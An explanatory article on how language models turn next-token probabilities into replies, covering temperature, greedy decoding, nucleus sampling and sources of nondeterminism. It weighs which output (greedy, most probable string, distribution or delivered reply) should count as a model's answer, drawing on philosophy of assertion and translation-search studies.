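# Greedy decoding, temperature and nondeterminism: which output counts as a language model's answer

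## From next-token probabilities to a written answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose the reply one token at a time. In most products the choice is partly random, so the same model can give different replies to the same question. Anyone reporting "the model's answer" must first decide which reply, if any, counts as the answer.

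The problem comes up in ordinary evaluation work. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false, sending the identical prompt ten times per hypothesis. In the 2025 round, on GPT-5 mini, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. On the remaining 13.2%, about 95 hypotheses, it gave both answers. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, a press release on the study, Cicek mentions several cases that split five true, five false. (The release's figure of 73% is the share right every time. The share with a stable answer, right or wrong, was 86.8%.)

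If a model outputs "true" six times and "false" four times for the same hypothesis, an evaluator could report the majority answer, the first reply, or the six-to-four split. The evaluator could also turn off the randomness and report the single resulting reply, called the temperature-zero output. These options can give different results, and choosing among them requires some knowledge of how the model generates text.

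### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

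The decoder then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this loop in *Speech and Language Processing* with a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely first token, and once the decoder has appended it, "Darwin" should be the most likely next one. The loop stops when the decoder picks a special end-of-text token or the reply reaches a length limit.

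Each token joins the context for the next, so an early pick affects everything after it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes a customer-support system in which a difference of a few tokens determines whether the software looks up an order or escalates the case. Similarly, if the decoder happens to pick "False" first when answering a true-or-false question, the network computes the whole explanation from a context that already contains "False".

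Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning, visible or hidden, comes from the same token loop, so random picks made during it also affect the answer. When the decoder reaches the verdict, "True" may have nearly all the probability, even though different reasoning would have favoured "False".

### Temperature and greedy decoding

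Temperature is a number T by which the decoder divides every logit before applying softmax. A token i with logit z_i then has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by 1 changes nothing, so T=1 gives the model's own probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T=1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and A's probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following values (rounding makes two of the rows sum to 1.01).

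| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of the tokens never changes. Dividing A's formula by B's cancels the sums and leaves

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \exp\left(\frac{z_A - z_B}{T}\right)$$

If token A's logit is one higher than token B's, A is 2.7 times as likely as B at T=1, 7.4 times as likely at T=0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at T=2. As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, so the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. In the limit, the decoder always chooses that token. This is called greedy decoding, and it needs no random draw.

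Setting T=0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the setting treats it as a special case, which Hydari and Iqbal describe as usually "greedy or near-greedy decoding". They also note that when tokens tie for the highest probability, the mathematical limit splits the probability evenly among them, whereas a greedy routine picks one by a fixed rule, typically the lowest index. If "True" and "False" tied exactly, the temperature-zero answer would depend on their order in the vocabulary.

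Sampling at a low but nonzero temperature leaves some randomness, and how much depends on the margin, the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four candidates in which the top two logits are 1.2 and 0.9. At T=0.1, the second token still has a probability of 0.05. A and B above have a margin of 1 rather than 0.3, so at the same temperature B has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen.

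According to Jurafsky and Martin, practitioners do not use greedy decoding with large language models, because text made only of the most predictable tokens is generic and often repetitive. This claim describes products better than evaluations, where temperature zero is still an option, though a disputed one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning that lowering the temperature may bias the score. There is no agreed value above zero either. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that people typically choose a temperature for each application by ad hoc experimentation.

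### Nucleus sampling

At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, and in a large vocabulary the probabilities of absurd tokens add up. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a low probability. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, or top-p. At each step, the decoder ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It sets the other probabilities to zero, divides the remaining ones by their sum so that they total one, and samples a token from the resulting distribution.

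In the three-token example with p=0.9 and T=1, A has a probability of only 0.67, below the threshold. A and B together have 0.91, so the decoder keeps both and excludes C. After renormalisation, A has 0.665/0.910, or 0.73, and B has 0.27. If the decoder first applies T=2, though, A and B together have only 0.81, so it keeps C as well. A report that gives top-p without the temperature therefore doesn't specify which tokens the decoder could have drawn.

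The size of the set also changes from step to step. Holtzman and colleagues found that it tends to range from one to a thousand candidates, depending on how concentrated the probabilities are. Top-p always keeps the most likely token, so it doesn't affect greedy decoding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives typical thresholds of 0.99 or 0.999 for its Claude models, which exclude only the least likely tokens.

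### The probability of a whole reply

The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens before it:

$$P(y_1 \ldots y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{i-1})$$

A string's probability is conventionally the product of its token probabilities at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Using a different temperature or top-p changes those token probabilities, and so the chance that a user will see the string.

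The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A 50-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.005. When sampling, even a model with a strong preference at every step will therefore rarely repeat a reply of that length word for word. This doesn't mean the content is unstable, because different strings, such as "It was Darwin" and "Charles Darwin wrote it", can give the same answer.

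There are also far too many strings to check. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of 20 tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues state that finding the most likely sequence is not tractable. Greedy decoding avoids the search by choosing the most likely token at each step, which does not guarantee the most likely sequence.

### Where the variation comes from

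Two replies to the same question can differ because tokens are sampled at random, because of numerical differences in the computation, or because someone has changed the model or the prompt behind the interface. Controlling one of these causes does not control the others.

A sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, generates a number in that interval, and picks the token whose range contains it. In the example at T=1, A covers 0 to 0.67, B covers 0.67 to 0.91, and C covers the rest, so a draw of 0.80 yields B. At T=0.5, A covers 0 to 0.87, so the same draw yields A. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose starting value, the seed, fixes the entire sequence. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle if the seed, weights, context, settings and arithmetic all match. Hydari and Iqbal provide a demonstration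 where two copies of a small GPT-2 model, run on an ordinary processor with the same seed, should produce identical text.

On a commercial service, the arithmetic often differs between runs of the same prompt. Computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on how the server runs the job, including which other requests it processes at the same moment. This shifts the logits slightly, which can change the most probable token when the top candidates are close. Jurafsky and Martin state that greedy decoding always generates the same string if the context and the probabilistic model are the same, but because of rounding, a live service may not supply the same probabilities twice. *GYROval* quotes the statement in Anthropic's documentation that temperature-zero results "will not be fully deterministic". Setting a seed does not prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the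 random draw of tokens.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines this numerical variation in the token probabilities and distinguishes it from the effect of temperature. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution predictably, while the numerical effect adds noise to it. The noise is also present during sampling, and it is notable except where probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. Precision errors can also make the temperature-zero output differ from the greedy output. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because operations running at different levels of precision identified different tokens as the most probable.

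Changes behind the interface are harder for an outsider to detect. Jurafsky and Martin explain that providers silently add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question, and that Claude Opus 4's is 1,700 words long. When a provider edits those instructions, the next evaluator to type the same question is in effect running a different prompt.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding product in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model itself. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and added a system-prompt line that capped the length of replies. In later tests, Anthropic removed system-prompt lines to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two Claude models, and the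 company withdrew the length limit.

Repeating the question does not average such effects away. During a routing fault in August 2025, Anthropic sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour to servers with a different configuration. Follow-up requests tended to land on the same wrong server, so repeated replies could agree with one another and still misrepresent the model. In the ChatGPT study, Cicek and colleagues attribute the flips to sampling, which probably explains most of them, but repeating a prompt ten times in a public product cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of rounding or changes on the provider's side.

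### Why the choice matters for honesty

Calling a model truthful or lying assumes that some output counts as its statement. Suppose A is the true answer to a question, B and C are false, and each is a complete reply. At temperature zero, apart from rounding effects, the model always answers A and gets full marks on a truthfulness test. At temperature 1, it gives a false answer one time in three, although the logits are identical in both tests. Someone who receives B might accuse the model of lying because it "really" says A, but that accusation works only if there is a special reason to treat the temperature-zero output as what the model says.

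*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes the same instability. At any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent replies to the same question, some true and some false, and sensitivity to context cannot explain the difference. The title's conclusion is much stronger than an evaluator needs. An evaluator faces a problem even if every reply is meaningful, because the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 do not by themselves determine which of the three answers the model has stated, or whether it has stated any.

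## Which output could count as what the model says

At least six things could be called a model's answer to a question, and they can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and a model has only four possible replies. At T=1 it gives "Wallace" a probability of 0.35, "Charles Darwin" 0.25, "Darwin" 0.20 and "It was Darwin" 0.20. (These are invented numbers, and the first word of each reply fixes the rest.)

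| Candidate | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | The reply built from the top token at every step | "Wallace" |
| Most probable string | The complete reply with the highest probability | "Wallace" |
| Most frequent meaning | The answer with the largest share once replies that mean the same count together | Darwin, with 0.65 |
| Delivered reply | The one output that one user received | Any of the four |
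| Whole distribution | Every possible reply with its probability | The four probabilities |
| Deployed system's output | Whatever a product returns with its own system prompt and settings | Depends on the settings |

The greedy output is also the most probable string here, though the two can differ on longer replies. Both are wrong because the probability of Darwin is split among three phrasings. At T=1, 65% of users would read that Darwin wrote the book. At T=0.25, the most likely first word gains probability from the others, and the figure falls to 32%. A provider could therefore reverse what most users read by changing only the temperature.

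To count as the model's answer, an output should ideally meet five criteria. It should be unique, since "the answer" implies that there is only one. It should be repeatable, so that a second evaluator can check the first one's report. It should reflect what the model represents as true, to whatever extent a network's internal states represent anything. It should be what people receive. Someone should also be accountable for it, as a human speaker is for an assertion.

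No candidate passes all five tests. The delivered reply reached a real person, who can complain to the provider about it, but the next person may get a different one. The whole distribution is fixed for a given prompt and settings, and an evaluator can estimate it by sampling, but no single user ever sees it. The most probable string is unique unless there is a tie, but usually nobody can find it. The most frequent meaning can stay the same when the wording changes, but an evaluator must first decide which replies mean the same thing, and there is no most frequent meaning for the hypotheses that ChatGPT called true five times and false five times. The deployed system's output reaches people, but it comes from the model, instructions and settings together, and the provider can change any of these overnight.

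### The case for and against greedy output

The greedy output does well on uniqueness and repeatability. In their preprint *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) oppose treating it as the standard but accept that it would never vary if the arithmetic were exact.

A defender of greedy decoding can add that it doesn't pick the answer at random. Suppose a model gives the true answer A a probability of 0.67 and the false answer B 0.24. If a user receives B through sampling, that result came from one random number, and it seems unfair to judge the model by it when the model gave A the higher probability.

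The network contributed more to B than this defence implies. The random number generator has no information about the question. It selects B about a quarter of the time because the network assigned B that probability. If the network had assigned B a probability of one in a million, almost no user would have seen it.

An evaluator who sees only the greedy output also cannot tell a near-guess from a firm preference. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Greedy decoding yields "eggs", just as it would if "eggs" had a probability of 0.999. Similarly, a model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 can have the same greedy output as one that gives a single answer 0.98.

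Sampling at temperatures above zero can also be deterministic. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, contrasts an idealised interpretation of sampling, in which each token is a truly random variable, with a literal one, in which the output only appears random. On the literal interpretation, a sampled reply is as much a function of its input as a greedy reply is, if the input includes the seed. Greedy decoding still has the modest advantage of needing no seed.

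Greedy decoding also looks only one token ahead. It picks the model's top choice at each step, but the complete reply may not be the one the model rates most likely. And since most products sample, an evaluator who reports greedy text as what the model tells people is reporting text that users rarely see.

### What theories of assertion imply about sampling

Philosophers have asked whether a language model can assert anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides accounts of assertion into normative ones, which treat certain norms as essential to the practice, and descriptive ones. The accounts below mostly concern speakers and meanings rather than decoders, so their consequences for temperature largely have to be inferred.

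In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an entity to be capable of assertion. It must produce outputs with descriptive functions, meaning that they serve to describe how things are. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may meet the first but still fails the second.

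If training gives outputs their descriptive function, a reply sampled at T=1 should have that function as much as a greedy one. The false answer B would then be a failed description, even though it had a low probability. Temperature also doesn't affect whether the model can be sanctioned, since a user cannot penalise it for either A or B.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a human agent. The choice of output matters for these. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that refunds are available for 60 days, the customer has grounds to hold the shop to that, even if the greedy output was 30 days. So the delivered reply has the best claim to be a proxy assertion, and the person or company behind it is also responsible for the decoding settings.

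Researchers disagree about whether proxies solve the problem. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers on the subject assign responsibility to a chatbot's owners, but argues that people cannot make sense of their exchanges with chatbots without attributing responsibility to the chatbots themselves. That leaves a choice between broadening the notion of responsibility and denying that chatbots produce real speech. People who blame a chatbot are reacting to something they have read, which gives evaluators another reason to look at the delivered reply.

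In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that present-day models cannot assert anything. Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge in the way that giving one's word does. When this works as it should, the speaker considers the listener's goal and tries to get things right for them, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. A listener who discovers that the speaker didn't care loses the justification that the assertion would otherwise have given. Almotahari argues that present-day models are incapable of this respect, so they cannot be the cooperative speakers that assertion requires.

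The evidence that models lack respect is indirect. In a joint activity, one partner's respect obliges the other to return it. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot showed the user no respect that had to be returned. Yet Almotahari allows that an adult may show discursive respect to a very young child without being owed any, because the two are so unequal. A critic could say the same of a chatbot and its user, which would weaken the inference but would not show that chatbots respect anyone.

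Almotahari quotes a rival view from the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. They ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it over the loudspeaker but not when a computer makes the same one, given that it serves the same function and travellers learn from it in the same way. On their reasoning, the announcement that went out is presumably what counts. Almotahari replies that travellers learn from the computer's announcement differently, because the computer isn't cooperating with them.

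If Almotahari is right, temperature makes no difference to whether a model asserts, because greedy decoding removes a random draw without giving the model any concern for the listener. Almotahari suggests that models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, which would make them indicators rather than informants. The useful question about a clock is which reading best matches the time, not which reading is its assertion. Similarly, the useful question about a language model is which decoding method gives the most accurate answers, and experiments can settle that.

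*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker intends. Language models learn statistical relations between tokens and, according to the paper, have no intentions of this kind.

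Sampling provides one piece of evidence. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical woman, Sita, who is asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She can word her answer in many ways, but all of them express the same proposition, because she is reporting a belief about the route. The tokens a model samples from don't share content in this way. Some are meaningless fragments, and others lead to replies that contradict each other.

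This contrast is strongest where a model's replies conflict. In the ChatGPT study, the verdict stayed the same on most hypotheses, so the replies on those varied in wording much as Sita's would. A person with no settled view might also give different answers on different days. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on sampling. Greedy decoding would remove the contradictions between runs, but the model would still lack the intentions, and its single reply would be as meaningless as the sampled ones.

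Other philosophers dispute the premise about intentions. The paper discusses Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who hold that a word can refer to something simply because the speaker picked it up from a community that uses it that way. A student who has read one unreliable web page about Peano can still say something false about Peano, and on their view a model can too. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, offers what he considers a more direct argument that models use language rather than merely appear to. If either view is right, a false reply is a meaningful sentence whether it was sampled or decoded greedily.

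Even if the outputs are meaningless, people learn things from them. According to the paper, this is because readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had produced it and so supply an "ersatz meaning", as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to form a sentence. Readers can do this only with text they see, so on this account too, the delivered reply is the output that has a meaning for someone, even though the model did not put it there.

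Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction, and that users take part in "prop-oriented make-believe". This is pretence that helps people talk about a real object, as when someone says a town is on the heel of the Italian boot. Mallory holds that users can gain knowledge this way, and connects the study of chatbots with the epistemology of scientific instruments.

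The two halves of this view lead to different choices of output. In the make-believe, a character has just told the user something, and that must be the delivered reply. A second, conflicting sample spoils the pretence because the character has now contradicted itself. If the chatbot is an instrument, however, conflicting samples are ordinary scatter. A chemist whose balance shows slightly different weights takes several readings and reports an average with an error range. Someone using a sampled model as a stochastic measuring device should likewise take several replies and report their distribution. Repetition reduces only random error, though, so it won't correct for a balance that always reads two grams too high.

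### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game that seems to show that a model can reveal an answer it never had. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A human opponent would choose an object at the start, perhaps a teapot, and check every question against it. The chatbot doesn't choose an object but generates each answer on the fly, and that answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects, but many may remain.

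Eventually the person gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its previous answers. If the person regenerates this reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it cannot have thought of an object at the start. They describe the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", meaning as a distribution over possibilities, until the decoder picks one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns a short form of the game into a web application for students, compares this with the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game. In Wheeler's version, the other players don't agree on a word beforehand and only have to keep their answers consistent.

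Regeneration is good evidence of whether an object was fixed in advance, but a single different object does not settle the matter. If the network's internal computations had settled on a teapot, and "teapot" had a probability of 0.9, sampling would still produce something else one time in ten. Knowing how often each object appears would therefore help. Ten different objects in ten regenerations would strongly suggest that none had been fixed, while nine teapots and a kettle would suggest that one had. Shanahan and colleagues offer the game as an illustration and give no counts.

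At temperature zero, the chatbot would name the same object every time, apart from rounding effects, but that wouldn't show that it had chosen the object at the start. To find out, an experimenter could ask for the object after three questions, rewind the conversation to before that request, continue the game, and ask again after fifteen. Suppose the greedy reply after three questions is "a teapot", but by question fifteen the chatbot has said that the object is alive. Then its answers were not based on an earlier choice of a teapot, even though both reveals were perfectly repeatable. Greedy output can therefore be repeatable without reporting anything that existed beforehand.

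A model can have an answer to a question of fact before it produces one, because training has already made some answers much more probable than others. In the game, by contrast, nothing in the prompt favours one object over the many others that fit. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot for the capital of France. It is likely to answer "Paris" because its training data contain the fact many times over, and regenerating the reply should change the wording but not the city. In another of their cases, developers froze a model's weights before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model names France, the 2018 winner. This answer is false, but training had made it probable before anyone asked the question.

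The result of the game also depends on whether the chatbot has written down an object. Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a chatbot could record one in a hidden monologue at the start. A model that writes out its reasoning could do this today. If the software kept the note between turns, regenerating only the final reply would normally give the same object, because the note is in the context, but regenerating the conversation from the start could give a different one. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning from resumed Claude Code sessions would have erased the note.

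Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot never commits to one character, just as it never commits to one object, and that the underlying model has no "true authentic voice". Lowering the temperature makes the most likely continuation even more likely, but if they are right, that continuation belongs to a character as much as the others do, so it cannot reveal what the model really thinks.

### Different settings, different models

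Shanahan and colleagues count the sampling procedure as part of the system that produces the characters. Beckers goes further and makes the settings part of the model's identity. He writes a language model M as a family of conditional distributions

$$P^{\alpha}_{M}(Y \mid X)$$

in which X is the prompt, Y is the output, and α stands for the settings that the user chooses, including the temperature. A different α gives a different distribution, so different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs". At one extreme the distribution reduces to a function, with one output for each prompt, and Beckers notes that temperature zero achieves this at least approximately.

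On this view, each choice of decoding settings defines a different member of a family of models, so an evaluator who tests at temperature zero and publishes the result as a finding about a product that samples at T=1 has tested the wrong model. It also follows that the question "What does this model say?" has no answer until someone specifies the settings.

The members of the family are closely related, however. If a token has probability p_i at T=1, its probability at any other positive temperature is

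$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Anyone who has all the next-token probabilities at one positive temperature can calculate them at any other. Greedy choices don't allow this, because they preserve only the most probable token at each step. It therefore makes sense to discuss which tokens the network gives higher probability separately from what a product with given settings will produce, as long as the speaker makes clear which is meant.

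Beckers's main interest is in what a model would have replied to a different prompt. His example is a model that answers "Blue" when someone asks for its favourite colour. To find out what it might have replied to a question about its favourite food, he argues, one simply asks it that question now. In symbols, with asterisks marking the hypothetical case,

$$P^*(Y^*=y^* \mid Y=y, X=x, X^*=x^*) = P(Y=y^* \mid X=x^*)$$

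The actual reply, y, no longer appears on the right-hand side, so knowing that the model produced "Blue" does not help to predict the hypothetical reply. Two other groups of researchers carry the randomness of the original run over to the new prompt, which biases the hypothetical reply towards the actual one. Beckers considers this method useful for some purposes but rejects it as a general account.

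People arguing over a chatbot's bad reply often make claims about what it "would have said", for example that it would have admitted the truth if the user had asked more plainly. On Beckers's account, there is generally no single reply that it would have given at a positive temperature. The user can instead run the plainer question many times and report how often the admission appears. Beckers notes that this is feasible for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which have few possible outputs, but infeasible when the outputs cover a large set of values.

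### The distribution, and the sentence that people read

Joshi and colleagues argue that the proper object of study is the whole distribution over outputs that a language model implements for each prompt, because reducing it to one "canonical" output hides the model's uncertainty. They separate three kinds of stability that people might want. Bitwise determinism means that the output is identical on every run. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same, although individual replies vary. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the task outcome stays the same. These correspond fairly well to three of the candidates, namely the greedy output, the whole distribution and the most frequent meaning.

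Joshi and colleagues use combative language in their preprint ("deterministic inference kills"), but they grant that identical outputs are very valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. They object to judging a model by those outputs. They report that single greedy runs underestimate both what models can do and how easily models fail when someone rewords the instructions, and that such runs miss rare but dangerous replies.

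If a harmful reply has a 1% probability at a product's settings and the greedy output is harmless, a greedy test will never find the harmful reply. A hundred independent samples at those settings have a 63% chance of including it at least once. An evaluator who wants to know what the product might do therefore needs the distribution, or at least many samples from it. This is a reason to study the distribution, but it doesn't show that the distribution is what the model says.

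The obvious objection to treating the distribution as what the model says is that people read sentences. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug reads one paragraph and acts on it. That paragraph can be true or false in a way that a set of probabilities over paragraphs can't, and the patient can quote it, believe it or complain about it. Almotahari describes an assertion as an invitation to believe a particular proposition, and a distribution over conflicting propositions is not such an invitation. Even someone who says "a 67% chance of A" has uttered a sentence about a distribution.

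This is a good argument against calling the distribution an utterance. It is a much weaker argument that one delivered reply represents the model, since another patient may have read the opposite. If a million people ask the question to which the model answers A, B or C with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, about 240,000 of them will read B and 90,000 will read C. None of them receives the distribution, but the provider can estimate it by sampling before anyone asks.

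## Whether greedy decoding finds the model's most probable answer

The greedy output need not be the most probable reply, and the most probable reply need not give the most probable answer. Suppose someone asks a model where a certain novelist was born. The first word is "Springfield" with a probability of 0.40, "Boston" with 0.35 or "Illinois" with 0.25. After "Springfield" comes "Ohio" (0.55) or "Illinois" (0.45). "Boston" ends the reply, and "Illinois" always continues as "Illinois, in Springfield". (These numbers are invented too.)

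| Complete reply | Probability at T=1 | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| "Springfield, Ohio" | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | Springfield, Ohio |
| "Springfield, Illinois" | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | Springfield, Illinois |
| "Boston" | 0.35 | Boston |
| "Illinois, in Springfield" | 0.25 | Springfield, Illinois |

Greedy decoding picks "Springfield" and then "Ohio", a reply with a probability of 0.22. The most probable string is "Boston", with 0.35. The most probable meaning is Springfield, Illinois, which two replies express with a combined probability of 0.43, and it would also be the most frequent meaning in a large sample. An evaluator who reported the greedy output as the model's best guess would name the least probable of the three birthplaces.

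Changing the temperature changes which birthplace leads:

| Temperature | Springfield, Ohio | Boston | Springfield, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each birthplace is the most probable at some temperature, so "the answer the model gives most often" is incomplete unless the temperature is specified. The table also shows that lowering the temperature doesn't lead to the most probable string. The decoder applies temperature to one token at a time, which favours "Springfield" and then "Ohio". If it applied temperature to complete replies instead, it would favour "Boston" as T approached zero.

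### Exact search and the empty string

To measure how often greedy decoding misses the most probable string, we need to find that string. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) did this for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding tokens never raises a string's probability, so their algorithm drops any partial string that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. In the birthplace example, once it has found "Boston" at 0.35, it can drop "Illinois" at 0.25, but it still has to check what follows "Springfield" at 0.40.

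They ran this search on a model that translated 2,169 English news sentences into German, and compared the results with those of greedy decoding and beam search. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, in this case ten, instead of one. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable string | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
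| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (10) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that greedy decoding missed the translation model's most probable output for nearly three in four sentences, but its translations were much better than the most probable ones. For over half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty string, meaning the model stopped before writing anything. This happened with almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still far too short.

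In *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (Huang and Yuan, 2023), an English-German translation model gave the empty output a probability of about 1 in 20,000 and the greedy translation about 1 in 2 million. The human translations, which were the best, had probabilities of around 1 in 10^18.

### Why the most probable string can be a bad one

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought failed to account for whether a translation conveys the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put at least part of the blame on searching for the most probable string (the mode). They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples at T=1 for each sentence. On German and English news, the distinct translations sampled for each sentence accounted for only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average.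 For Sinhala and Nepali test sentences, the figure was below 1%. For sentences where the empty string was sampled, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 samples.

Eikema and Aziz argue that because the probability is spread so thinly, the mode is "essentially arbitrary" and its faults are not necessarily the model's. A model whose most probable output is empty may still produce translations of the right length when sampled. Their samples matched human translations in length better than beam search did. But a typical single sample was a worse translation than the beam-search output, so these results are a reason to study many samples rather than trust one.

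*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the effect with a repeated draw in which outcome A has a probability of 0.8 each time. In 100 draws, the most probable sequence is all A's, but its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion. Sequences with roughly 80 A's are each less probable, but there are so many of them that together they have almost all the probability. Greedy decoding likewise picks the most probable token at every step, and the resulting text is unlike nearly everything the model would produce by sampling.

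Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode, or most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1−ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is a good translation as long as ε is below one third. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts, in which case the mode is a bad output unless ε is below about 8 × 10^-30. An exact search would return that bad output every time, even though sampling from the model would practically never produce it.

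Noise can also make the most probable output better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten errors on average and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of having none. (The paper gives this chance as 10^-100, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story has no errors, and greedy decoding would also spell every word correctly. Sampling is therefore not always the better guide to what a model has learned.

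To avoid the bad outputs, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable string with a given property, such as a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation model's most probable output overall was empty. Its most probable four-token output was "Four people died", and its most probable twelve-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Sufficiently long outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant. Searching for the most probable string can therefore produce good text when the length is fixed, but the researcher's choice of length partly determines what the text reports.

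Huang and Yuan reject Eikema and Aziz's defence. They argue that if a translation model's probabilities were accurate, its most probable output would be the best choice, so when that output is bad, the probabilities must be inaccurate. Their training data contained no empty translations, so such noise cannot explain why the model gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 20,000. Still, an error that small matters only because so many good translations share the remaining probability.

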